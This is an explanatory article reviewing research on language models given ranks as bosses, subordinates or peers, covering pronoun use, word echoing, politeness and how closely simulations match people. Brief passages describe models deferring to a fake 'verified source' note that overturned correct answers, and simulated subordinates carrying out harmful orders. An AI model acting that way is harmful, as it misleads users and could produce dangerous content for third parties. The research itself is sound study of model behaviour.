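# Giving language models a rank: do simulated bosses, subordinates and peers behave as people do?

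## What does it mean to give a language model a rank?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and whoever sets it up can tell it to play a character, such as a tutor, a judge or a head chef. The character often has a position above, below or level with somebody else, and that position is the model's rank. Social scientists give models ranks to simulate offices, courts and schools without hiring participants. Companies do it to organise several models into a team.

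In an invented example, a model has to write a message asking for a report that is a day late. If it is told "You are the manager", it might write, "The report was due yesterday. Send it to me by noon and tell me what held it up." If it is told "You are the employee" and the manager owes the report, it might write, "Sorry to chase, I know this week is hectic. Could you send the report over when you get a moment? I can't start the budget without it." If it is told "You are a colleague", it might write, "Any luck with the report? I'm stuck until I have your half." The model and the late report are the same in all three cases, but only the manager sets a deadline and demands an explanation, and only the employee apologises. Most people who have worked in an office would recognise this pattern, but that is much weaker evidence than measuring how people behave.

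### How a simulation runs

A role prompt tells a model which part to play in a conversation. It usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else. Many studies add a persona, a fuller description of the character's history, tastes and manner. In a University of North Carolina study of bosses and subordinates, *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), one agent plays "a history teacher who is also a Whig party sympathizer". The prompt normally also includes a goal, such as planning a course together or persuading the other speaker.

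Researchers first studied role prompts mainly as a way to get better answers. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, from "mother" to "software engineer", on 2,410 factual questions and found that none reliably beat a prompt with no role. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and much of the interest in role prompts has moved from a model's accuracy to how it deals with others.

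Those dealings require at least two agents. An agent is a model run as one participant, with its own prompt and memory, and the agents in a simulation are often copies of a single model. The program running the experiment sends the first agent its prompt and gets back an opening line, which it adds to a transcript. It then sends the transcript to the second agent with that agent's own prompt, adds the reply, and repeats the process for each turn. In the simplest version, an agent's only memory is the transcript it receives. Vijjini and colleagues had agents speak in a fixed order and let them see the whole dialogue but not each other's goals. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) used a looser arrangement, in which an agent could answer "Stay silent" if it had nothing new to add. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompts produce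 a different conversation each time and a single transcript is weak evidence.

Researchers then score the transcripts. Some measures only require counting, such as how often a speaker uses "I", or the deference rate, which is the share of trials in which a party moves its answer towards its partner's. Counting can't determine whether an employee agreed to something improper, so researchers often use an LLM judge, another language model that labels the transcripts, and compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

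The usual summary figure is the rank gap, the difference in a measure between the higher-ranked and the lower-ranked party. The gap alone doesn't show which role caused it. Suppose subordinates change their answer in 50% of trials and managers in 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If two agents of equal rank also change theirs in 50% of trials, the subordinate role had no effect and the manager role made the model less likely to change its answer. If equals change theirs in 30%, the whole gap comes from the subordinate role. A careful study therefore includes a peer condition, in which both parties have equal rank, as a baseline.

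### Rank in the prompt, in the message and in the rules

Studies of rank often do not distinguish between the rank given to the model, the rank claimed by whoever addresses it, and real control over what happens.

In one set of trials in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of the same small OpenAI model rate the sentiment of film reviews. Barkett then told one copy that it was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other that it was a "junior trainee". Each saw the other's rating and could revise its own, and pairs of equal status served as the baseline. The team leader could not reward or punish the trainee, so any difference between the two came from the labels. It is harder to tell which part of the labels caused it, because a trainee could defer to an expert who is probably right, or to a team leader whether right or not.

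Whoever the model is talking to can also claim a rank. Zheng and colleagues distinguished this from the model's own role by writing some prompts in the form "You are a lawyer" and others in the form "You are talking to a fireman". In everyday use, the user makes this claim. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who called the AI "Master" and sought its permission for routine decisions, and several others who required it to address them by deferential titles.

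Models' deference also depends on who vouches for a claim. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, attributed either to a user who claimed to be a domain expert or, in a note, to "the verified source". The note overturned 45 to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of the eight models, and in most of them it overturned more than the user did. A finding about deference to a boss in the chat therefore does not necessarily apply to a document that looks official.

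Real control does not depend on anyone believing a label. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) builds it into the rules of a game. Four agents draw money from a shared pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120. In the equal version, all four choose at once and can take at most $30 each. In the "king" version, three peasants choose first, and then the king, who has seen their choices, may take everything that remains. The king would keep this advantage even if every agent were called "player". Borah therefore defines hierarchy by the order of moves and the right to extract, but the set-up still used the words "king" and "peasant", so separate experiments on the labels were needed.

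In a conversation between two agents, the assigned rank and the claimed rank usually change together, because each agent is told both its own position and its partner's. To find out which rank matters, an experimenter has to tell only the manager about the manager's rank, and then tell only the employee.

### Power, status and norms

Organisational research has long distinguished power from status. In *Social Hierarchy*, Magee and Galinsky (2008) base power on a person's control over valued resources and status on the respect of others. A clerk who can delay a visa application has power but perhaps not much status, while a retired surgeon at a dinner party has status but perhaps not much power. In a formal hierarchy, with job titles and reporting lines, people in higher positions tend to have both. Magee and Galinsky note that these positions bring control over resources, deference from subordinates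 and a presumption that their holders are more able.

So the word "manager" in a prompt implies power, status and presumed competence together, but nothing enforces the power unless the task has rules like Borah's. Without such rules, a simulated manager can threaten to fire a simulated employee, and the threat may have no consequences for either of them.

A role is a position that comes with expected behaviour, for superiors as well as subordinates, and peers are parties whose positions are level. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) distinguishes empirical expectations, about what others typically do, from normative expectations, about what one ought to do. Office workers might agree that people rarely contradict the boss in a meeting, but also that somebody should when the boss has the figures wrong. A model that plays an employee and keeps quiet about the error would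 then meet the empirical expectation but violate the normative one.

Agents' views of what is typical and what is acceptable can be measured separately. Muralidharan and colleagues had agents play a game in which each decides how much of a 10-unit allowance to put into a common pot. After every round, they privately asked each agent what a typical contribution was and what an acceptable one was. In the version with no discussion and no choice of partners, the agents ended up agreeing more closely about the typical contribution (a standard deviation of 0.32 units across agents) than about the acceptable one (0.49). Agents saw their own earlier answers in later rounds, and asking the questions raised average contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 units in all four models tested, none of them recent. Asking a simulated employee about office customs may therefore change how it behaves afterwards.

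### When does a simulation match people?

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces what people do. Suppose that human employees give way to their boss more often than the boss gives way to them. A faithful simulation has to pass five tests:

- Direction: the simulated employees also give way more than the boss.
- Size: the rank gap is about as wide as the human one.
- Spread: the simulated employees differ among themselves about as much as real ones, some docile and some stubborn.
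- Process: they give way in response to the same things.
- Stability: the result survives a rewording of the prompt.

Matching the direction of a human effect is the easiest test for a model to pass and the least informative, because a model that shows an effect in nearly every experiment will agree with the literature whenever the literature reports one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

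Hullman and colleagues report that simulated effects in two large collections of experiments correlated with the human effects but were too large. The correlation would be perfect even if a model exactly doubled every human effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* concludes that researchers still need human data to estimate how big an effect is.

A study of a game without ranks shows why a simulation's spread and decision process need checking as well as its average. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran a large human experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can profit by betraying a partner who cooperates. From nine models, they picked the one whose average came closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4. Its agents reproduced the early fall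 in cooperation and the later levelling off. But on a regular grid of players, cooperation rates varied less between agents than between people, with standard deviations of 0.069 and 0.170. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, some of the curves fitted the human data better, but the decision rule still didn't match people's.

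A lack of variation between individuals could be a serious problem in a simulated hierarchy. An office where everyone gives way 40% of the time has the same average as one where 40% of the staff always give way and the rest never do, but only the second has anyone who will reliably refuse a bad order. Researchers also can't establish the process by asking the model about it. *Bias Cascade* (2026) found that simulations failed to reproduce outcomes the models had predicted.

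Stability is a test of the experimenter's choices, and needs no human data. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measure sensitivity as

S = |E[Y(θ′) − Y(θ)]|

where θ is the original set-up, θ′ is the same set-up with one component changed, Y is the outcome and E is the average over repeated runs. They had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Switching the same strategic persona from a plain to a descriptive format cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%, so S was 75.2 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the largest shift between any two formats was 7.7 points. Both models have since had successors, which may be more or less touchy.

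Other rewordings have had smaller effects. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared prompts that began "You are participating", "Imagine you are a person" and "You have been recruited", with matching changes to the layout and instructions. Scores moved by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the experiment. A gap of three or four points between ranks falls within that range. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it is reason enough to test several wordings before trusting a small gap.

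### Realism and safety

A simulation could pass all five tests and still be unfit for use as an assistant. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, published in 1963, people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks to another person because an authority figure told them to. A model in a subordinate role that obeyed harmful orders as often as people do would simulate human obedience accurately, but it would be dangerous to use. If its developers trained it to refuse every such order, it would be safer, but its behavior would no longer be evidence about human obedience.

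Much office behaviour raises no such conflict. Nobody is worse off if a simulated boss says "we" more often than a simulated employee does, so Vijjini and colleagues treat pronouns and matching a partner's style as questions of realism. They treat authority bias (giving a statement more weight because a higher-ranked person made it) and harmful compliance (carrying out a request that one ought to refuse) as questions of safety. This division is a little too neat, because people also show authority bias and harmful compliance, and a simulated office without them would be unrealistic.

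Faithfully simulated obedience also matters more when the model has to produce something that can cause harm outside the simulation. A simulated employee who agrees to falsify an imaginary firm's accounts does no real damage, but if the employee writes out a correct recipe for poison because the simulated boss asks for one, anyone who reads the transcript can use it.

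## Do models playing bosses and subordinates talk as people do?

Researchers can count small words such as "I", "we" and "the" to compare a simulated boss with a real one before either has decided anything. Speakers rarely choose these words deliberately.

### "I" and "we" among people

Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues (2014), in *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies*, found that people in charge say "I" less than others do. In one of their five studies, the researchers randomly picked a leader for each of 41 four-person groups, which spent 30 minutes on a joint decision. "I" words (including "me" and "my") made up 4.3% of the leaders' words and 5.6% of the other members'. "We" words made up 2.1% of the leaders' words and 1.6% of the others'.

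These are rates. Leaders said "I" more times in total because they talked more, averaging 1,077 words against 645 for other members. Multiplying the averages gives about 46 uses of "I" for a leader and 36 for another member, so a listener who only counted them would probably conclude, wrongly, that leaders use the word at a higher rate.

Kacewicz and colleagues explain the pattern by attention, with people of higher rank attending more to others and people of lower rank attending more to themselves. An employee who writes "I just wondered if I could check something" is monitoring their own performance in a way that the boss doesn't need to. The American Scholar's *The Powerless I* reports that the pattern held in person and in writing, both when researchers assigned the ranks and when the ranks already existed, as in emails between a student and a professor. Still, Körner, Overbeck and colleagues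 (2024), in *The language of power*, describe the published literature on power and word use as only initial evidence, so the human benchmark is itself somewhat uncertain.

### An experiment with groups of four agents

Deng and Mihalcea (2025), in *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, repeated the group experiment with language models. They ran 41 groups of four agents, chose a leader at random in each group, and gave the agents demographic backgrounds that matched the original experiment's statistics. The agents played consultants who had to rank proposals for improving a fictitious company's customer service, such as training the staff or collecting feedback. Each agent first ranked the proposals alone. The four then discussed them for three rounds in a fixed speaking order, all knowing that the leader would make the final decision. Each agent also had to put its name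 and role before its speech, so the word "leader" or "subordinate" kept reappearing in the transcript.

Deng and Mihalcea tried four persona prompts from earlier research:

- a name, an age and a list of innate traits
- an order to speak exactly like the character, copying its style and vocabulary
- an order to adopt the character's identity and stay in strict accordance with it
- an order to assume that it is the character and never to mention being an AI

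They tested 14 models from OpenAI's GPT family and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with four prompts, for 56 combinations. They asked whether the agents showed the human pattern and answered "Barely." The leader used "I" significantly less than the others in four combinations, three with GPT-4o and one with a small Qwen model. The leader used "we" significantly more in another four, three with GPT-4 and one with the same Qwen model. No combination produced both halves of the human pattern.

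In the Llama 3.1 models, the leader used "I" more than the subordinates did, the reverse of the pattern in people. This held at all three sizes and with every prompt, with differences of 0.42 to 1.73 percentage points.

"Barely" understates how close GPT-4o came to people, at least for "I". With the prompt that demanded the character's exact style, its leaders used "I" 39% less than its subordinates did (1.11% of their words, compared with 1.82%), a bigger proportional difference than in people. With the prompt that listed traits, the difference was only 12% and not statistically significant.

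Leaders' tendency to talk more than other members was also weaker in GPT-4o than in people. Human leaders produced 67% more words than other members, whereas GPT-4o's leaders produced 15 to 38% more, a difference that was significant with only one of the four prompts. This may be partly because the fixed speaking order gave each agent the same number of turns. A simulated leader could talk more only by taking longer turns, while a human leader can also interrupt or answer everybody.

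Deng and Mihalcea then gave GPT-4o a more elaborate agent design, adapted from earlier work on simulated communities. The agent wrote three sentences of reflection on the situation after each round and a three-sentence plan before speaking. The "I" gap reversed with all four prompts, with leaders using "I" 0.44 to 0.70 points more than subordinates. Deng and Mihalcea suggest that explicit reasoning disrupts something that people do automatically. Another possible explanation is that a leader's plan tends to consist of things the leader intends to do ("I will summarise the options"), and the speech then repeats the plan. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

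They also tested whether the models could identify the human pattern, by asking who uses each type of pronoun more: the leader, the subordinate or both equally. They asked each question six times, with the answers in different orders. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer for "I" all six times, but none of the four prompts made it show the pattern in conversation.

This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds, because the same model got the question about "we" wrong all six times. A model that answered "subordinate" to everything would get the same scores. Qwen 2.5 14B is a better example of a model that can identify the patterns but doesn't produce them. It was right five times out of six about "I" and six out of six about "we", but it showed neither pattern with any prompt.

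### An experiment with pairs of colleagues

Vijjini and colleagues gave their agents jobs instead of the label "leader". Their 14 role pairs included principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and others from courts, police stations, kitchens, laboratories, sports teams and several kinds of office. For each role, they drew personas from PersonaHub, a collection of more than 200,000 character descriptions. They kept descriptions that named the role within the first five words and dropped those of anyone "former" or "retired", which left about ten pairs of personas for each pair of roles.

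A job title doesn't guarantee a hierarchy, especially when the persona includes other details. The researchers therefore showed three human raters 50 pairs of personas and asked which character in each pair had the higher status, if either did. On average, the raters saw a difference in 96.5% of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These ratings don't show whether the models also saw a difference in status.

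For the pronoun test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a joint task and an opening for each pair. In one case, an assistant principal and a history teacher had to design a course unit on the law and history of the Gulf region. A single model then played both parts in each conversation. The test covered six models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, a Phi model from Microsoft, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and 576 conversations in total.

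The table shows each pronoun as a share of the speaker's words, with the human figures from Kacewicz and colleagues at the top. The percentage change is from the lower rank to the higher.

| Speakers | "I", lower rank | "I", higher rank | Change | "We", lower rank | "We", higher rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 4.3% | −23% | 1.6% | 2.1% | +31% |
| GPT-5 | 1.15% | 0.77% | −33% | 3.15% | 3.71% | +18% |
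| GPT-4.1 | 2.32% | 1.66% | −28% | 2.94% | 3.66% | +24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48% | 2.39% | −4% | 4.13% | 4.30% | +4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08% | 2.02% | −3% | 3.91% | 4.07% | +4% |
| Phi | 0.35% | 0.36% | +3% | 1.30% | 1.34% | +3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0% | 0.80% | 0.79% | −1% |

Vijjini and colleagues report a statistically significant human pattern in every model except Qwen and Phi. "When we tell a chatbot it's the boss, it starts talking like a boss," Vijjini told PsyPost, a psychology news site (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*). That describes the two GPT models reasonably well but overstates the effect in Llama. The 8B model's bosses used one "I" fewer in about 1,700 words, a gap of 0.06 points, while the standard deviation between conversations was about 1.1 points. Detecting so small a gap by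 simply comparing two averages would take thousands of conversations, although comparing the two speakers within each conversation might take far fewer.

How closely the GPT models match people depends on whether the gap between bosses and subordinates is measured in points or as a percentage. GPT-5's bosses used "I" 0.38 points less than its subordinates, which is less than a third of the human gap of 1.3 points. But GPT-5 seldom uses "I" at all, so the same gap means its bosses used "I" 33% less than its subordinates, compared with 23% less in people. Bosses used "we" more than subordinates, and here GPT-5's gap is slightly larger than the human one in points (0.56 against 0.5) but smaller as a percentage (18% against 31%).

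Ratios are better for testing whether rank changes a habit by the same factor in both sets of speakers, especially when one set is talking aloud and the other is writing. Differences in points are closer to what a reader of the transcript would notice. Per 1,000 words, a human leader says "I" 13 fewer times than a subordinate, and GPT-5's boss says it about four fewer times. Reporting only one of these measures can make the same model seem to overstate or understate the effect of rank.

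The largest difference in the table, which neither calculation shows, is that people of both ranks said "I" at least twice as often as "we", while all six models used "we" more than "I" in both ranks. GPT-5's subordinates used "I" less and "we" more than real leaders did, so by the human figures we would take them all for bosses. The joint task probably accounts for some of this, since two colleagues planning a course have plenty of reasons to write "we could". But it doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-4o also used "we" more than "I" in Deng and Mihalcea's ranking task, which was modelled on the human one.

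The table has no peer condition, so it doesn't show which of the two roles produced the gap. The researchers also ran the GPT models in Sotopia, a framework for simulating social interactions, but prompted the other models directly. Sotopia capped each turn at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Several turns are much longer in a sample conversation from Llama 3.1 8B, run outside Sotopia. The contrast between the GPT models and the rest may therefore be partly due to the set-up.

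Another check in the study suggests that set-up matters. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B continue conversations that began with nine turns of existing human dialogue, the "I" gap grew from 0.06 points to 0.31, while the "we" gap hardly changed (0.16 to 0.20). The researchers nonetheless conclude that the human opening made little difference.

### Why the two experiments disagree about Llama

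The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, some of OpenAI's models used "I" less when they played the superior. The results conflict mainly for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which both teams tested. These models used "I" more than their subordinates when they led a group, but very slightly less when they played the boss in a pair.

Sample size doesn't explain this, because Deng and Mihalcea found significant gaps in the opposite direction for Llama with every prompt, several times larger than 0.06 points. With 41 groups, they could easily have missed a gap of 0.06 points, but then they would have found no significant gap.

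The label is a more likely explanation. Deng and Mihalcea told their leader, "You as a leader ultimately have the authority to make the final decision", and the word "leader" then headed each of its turns. A model trained on a lot of text about leaders may well respond with announcements like "As the leader, I have decided". A simulated principal's rank is only implied, and the prompt gives it nothing in particular to decide.

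The number of speakers and the task might add to this. In a group of four, somebody has to sum up, and a leader summing up for three subordinates has to say which of them it agrees with. Ranking a list also involves giving personal opinions ("I'd put training first"), while designing a course involves making joint plans. But a task that involves giving opinions should raise everybody's use of "I", and would produce a gap between ranks only if the leader had more opinions to give or had to give them more firmly.

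Finding the cause would take fairly little work. A researcher could run the ranking task with a principal and three teachers, then remove the sentence about authority, then cut the group to two, changing one thing each time. The authority sentence seems the most likely cause, but this is a guess until someone runs the test.

Even if we don't know the cause, the disagreement counts against using Llama as a stand-in for people. The human pattern held in both group discussions and emails, and with both assigned and existing ranks, but Llama's reversed between two ordinary ways of setting up a hierarchy. All the models in both experiments now have successors, and these results don't show whether the newer models are more consistent.

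### How people echo each other

Unlike pronoun rates, which describe each speaker separately, language coordination is a speaker's shift towards their partner's use of function words, the small words that hold a sentence together. If a colleague's messages are full of "the" and "a", the replies may start to contain more of them, usually without anyone noticing.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, measured this in people with eight types of word, which they call markers: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers. For a given speaker, partner and marker, they calculate

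C = P(marker in reply | marker in partner's message) − P(marker in reply)

The first term is the probability that a reply contains the marker, given that the message it answers does. The second is the probability that any reply to that partner contains it. Suppose a lawyer uses a quantifier such as "all" or "some" in 30% of replies to a judge, but in 36% of replies to remarks that contained a quantifier. Then C is 0.06. A lawyer who used quantifiers constantly, whatever the judge had just said, would score zero, because C measures immediate echoes, not general resemblance. C is calculated separately for each speaker, since the lawyer can echo the judge without the judge echoing the lawyer.

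The researchers applied it to 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and justices in the US Supreme Court. Lawyers echoed justices more than justices echoed lawyers. Lawyers also echoed the Chief Justice more than the other justices, and the justices who eventually voted against them more than those who voted for them. This last result suggests that the need to persuade someone matters as well as formal rank.

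The results from about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors fit the theory less well. Editors can be elected as administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors. People echoed administrators more than they echoed ordinary editors, as the researchers had predicted. But administrators also echoed other people more than ordinary editors did, although the theory says that powerful people echo less.

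Following the same people over time explained the puzzle. Future administrators already echoed others a lot before they had power, even more than the candidates who lost. After winning, they echoed others less and others echoed them more, with the biggest change in the second month. So rank did lower coordination, but the people who win these elections coordinate a lot to begin with. A simulation in which one model plays every part avoids some of this confounding, as long as the high-rank and low-rank personas are equally sociable.

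The role of power is still in dispute. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, reanalysed the same two collections. They predicted whether a marker would appear in a reply from its count in the previous message and the power of that message's author. This reproduced an effect of power, clearly in the Supreme Court data but only for some markers on Wikipedia. When they also accounted for utterance length, the effect disappeared or reversed. They argue that people reuse words they have just heard mostly through an automatic effect of memory, which depends on low-level features of the text such as length. If powerful people speak for longer or shorter than others, the result can look like deference. Xu and colleagues don't deny that people sometimes adapt to their superiors on purpose, but they doubt that these word counts can detect it.

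Results for sentence structure show the opposite pattern. *Follow my language*, an analysis of two collections of human conversation, found that people in low-power positions matched the sentence structures of people in high-power positions, but not the reverse.

### A score from 0 to 8

Vijjini and colleagues used the same eight markers but a different calculation. They first had agents with the same role talk to each other, to establish that role's normal style. In their example, pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words to other principals and 4% of a teacher's words to other teachers. When a principal and a teacher talk, each coordinates on pronouns if its rate is closer to the other role's normal rate than to its own, so the principal coordinates if its rate is closer to 4% than to 1%. A speaker's score is the number of markers, out of eight, on which it coordinates.

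Across 1,270 conversations, subordinates scored 7.1 and bosses 6.7 with Llama 3.1 8B, 7.1 and 6.4 with Llama 3.1 70B, 7.1 and 7.0 with Qwen, and 6.6 and 6.0 with Phi. The subordinates scored slightly higher each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With GPT-4.1, subordinates scored 4.0 and bosses 3.9, and with GPT-5 they scored 4.2 and 4.0. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that most of the models coordinate mutually, with a weaker asymmetry than people show, and that the GPT models coordinate less. They suggest that heavy training to be concise and neutral might be the reason.

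A score of 4 out of 8 could be due to chance. If GPT-5 writes in nearly the same style as a principal and as a teacher, the two normal rates will be almost equal, and chance will decide which one a speaker ends up closer to. The scores would then be like the number of heads in eight fair coin tosses, which averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The standard deviations for the GPT models were similar, between 1.3 and 1.8, which is what we would expect from noise but doesn't prove that the scores are noise.

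The score also has no fixed value for "no coordination". Speakers who kept strictly to their own distinct styles would score 0, not 4. A 4 could come from complete convergence as well as from random variation. Suppose the principal and the teacher both settle on a rate of 3%. The principal is then closer to the teachers' 4% and counts as coordinating, while the teacher, who has moved towards the principal, does not. Whenever two speakers share a rate, exactly one of them gets the point, so their scores add up to 8. GPT-4.1's add up to 7.9 and GPT-5's to 8.2. These results are therefore compatible with both random variation and perfect convergence, and "less coordination" is only one way to read them.

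The high scores are odd too. By the study's definition, both speakers can get the point for a marker only if they have swapped places, with the principal now above the midpoint of 2.5% and the teacher below it. For Llama 3.1 8B the two scores add up to 13.8, which requires such a swap on at least 5.8 of the eight markers on average. It is possible that the agents took on each other's style to that extent, but this is hard to picture as mutual accommodation. The actual calculation may also have differed from the description. In a prompt for another experiment, the researchers define coordination differently, by comparing a speaker's averages when talking to partners of equal rank with the same speaker's averages when talking to partners of unequal rank.

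A shuffling test would help with both problems. The experimenter would randomly reassign the labels "boss" and "subordinate" in the transcripts many times, recalculating the score each time to see the range of values. If shuffled GPT transcripts also score about 4, the real score contains no information about rank.

The GPT models had the widest pronoun gaps of all, so a coordination score near chance would not mean that they ignore rank. The score can hide the effect because it counts "I" and "we" together as personal pronouns. GPT-5's bosses used less of one and more of the other, so the changes partly cancel.

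A researcher also could not simply apply the Supreme Court measure to the simulated conversations, which Vijjini and colleagues have published. That measure needs some messages without the marker for comparison. A turn of 150 words nearly always contains an article, a preposition and a pronoun, and when every message contains the marker, C is zero whatever the partner does. Counting how many times each marker appears, as Xu and colleagues did, would suit the long turns better and would also allow a check on length.

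### From turn 5 to turn 15

Vijjini and colleagues measured both effects at the fifth, tenth and fifteenth turns. The pronoun effect didn't always fade as a conversation went on, although they report that it does. The gap for "I" shrank in GPT-5, from 0.52 points to 0.46 and then 0.40, and in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.11 to 0.06. But over the same turns GPT-5's gap for "we" grew from 0.46 to 0.55, and Llama 3.1 70B's gap for "I" grew from 0.06 to 0.09.

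The figures may also understate the changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results at turn 15 are identical to those for whole conversations, which suggests that each figure covers all the turns up to that point. If GPT-5's figures are also cumulative and its turns are similar in length, its "I" gap in the last ten turns alone was about 0.34 points, roughly a third below the 0.52 of the first five.

Coordination scores rose between turns 5 and 15 in the smaller models. With Llama 3.1 8B, subordinates rose from 6.7 to 7.1 and bosses from 6.2 to 6.7. With Qwen, subordinates rose from 6.0 to 6.9 and bosses from 5.9 to 6.9. GPT-5 stayed between 3.9 and 4.3 throughout. Longer samples would probably raise the smaller models' scores even if the agents' style never changed, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the agents gradually adapted to each other. After five turns a speaker has produced few words,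 so the measured rates are erratic and pull the score towards 4, the value expected by chance. With more words, the rates become steadier and any real tendency is easier to see. If GPT-5's score is noise, more words should leave it at about 4.

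## Do models follow the manners and duties that go with rank?

Most people think about how to ask the boss for a favour, though they choose their pronouns with little thought. The standard account of how they decide what to say comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). It starts from "face", which *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) defines as a person's public self-image. Requests and criticisms threaten face, and the bigger the threat, the more polite the speaker needs to be.

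### The weight of a request

Brown and Levinson work out the size of the threat by adding three things:

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

S is the speaker and H is the hearer. W is the weight of the request, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. Suppose that someone needs a colleague of many years to check a long report by tomorrow. Each term runs from 1 to 5, and D and R are the same whoever the colleague is, so only P changes. The numbers and wordings are invented.

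| Request to | D | P | R | W | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boss | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | "I'm so sorry to ask at short notice, but might you have time to look at my report before tomorrow?" |
| A peer | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | "Could you look at my report before tomorrow? I'll do yours next week." |
| A subordinate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | "Please check this report by tomorrow." |

Rank is only one term in the sum that gives a request its weight. A manager's request that a subordinate cancel a holiday (R = 5) also has a weight of 7, as does an employee's request to borrow a pen from the boss (R = 1). A simulated boss who apologises may therefore still be in role. To test whether a model follows the theory, an experimenter would have to vary the size of the request as well as the rank.

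Speakers can deal with the weight in several ways. They can be blunt ("Check this"). They can use positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments, interest or a sense of being on the same side ("You always spot my mistakes, have a look at this one"). They can use negative politeness, which makes the imposition seem smaller through the apologies, hedges and indirect questions found in an employee's grovelling email ("Would you by any chance have a minute?"). Or they can hint ("I do wish somebody could check this"). As the weight grows, the theory predicts that speakers will move from bluntness through positive and then negative politeness to hints, and finally say nothing.

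### What happens to people's manners when they are promoted

If the theory is right, people should become less polite when they gain power. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, tested this partly on Wikipedia's elections for administrators. They had five US residents rate the politeness of each of more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They then trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to score about 400,000 requests from 0 to 1.

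Requests with "please" in the middle ("Could you please say more") tended to get high ratings, while those starting with "please" ("Please do not remove warnings") tended to get low ones, probably because "please" at the start tends to introduce an order. Requests with "could you" and "would you" also got higher ratings than those with "can you" and "will you".

Before their elections, future administrators had an average politeness score of 0.46, compared with 0.37 for candidates who went on to lose and 0.39 for editors who weren't administrators. After the vote, the winners became less polite and the losers more polite. Echoing was likewise high before a successful election and lower after it.

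The change in power may not be the whole explanation. If voters favored editors who happened to be unusually polite at the time, the winners would later become less polite and the losers more polite, even if the election itself had no effect. The Stack Exchange results also fit the theory but have their own problems. People who had asked a question made politer requests (0.65) than people replying to them (0.52), but the two kinds of request also differ in how much they impose, since a reply that asks for more detail is usually meant to help the asker. Among question-askers, those with a low reputation scored 0.68 and those with a high reputation 0.64, a small gap given the large difference in standing.

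Managers also differ from one another, so simulated bosses should too. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) examined emails from the energy company Enron for overt displays of power, meaning remarks that threaten the other person's face and reinforce the difference in status. Male managers made significantly more of these remarks to their subordinates than female managers did.

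### Models hedge where people would praise

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of human and model politeness, but it covers feedback rather than requests. It used short scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, a presentation. Each scenario gave the speaker's true opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and usually a goal, which was to be informative, kind, or both.

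In one experiment, models chose from eight answers, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". GPT-4o's choices matched people's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.11. Even the better models usually chose a single answer for each situation, while people's choices were spread over several. When the goal was only to inform, models sometimes still softened bad news, whereas people often just said that the work was bad.

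In the other experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies to the same scenarios. Another 156 people then compared a model's reply with a human's, and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative (72%) and weakest when there was no stated goal (about 58%).

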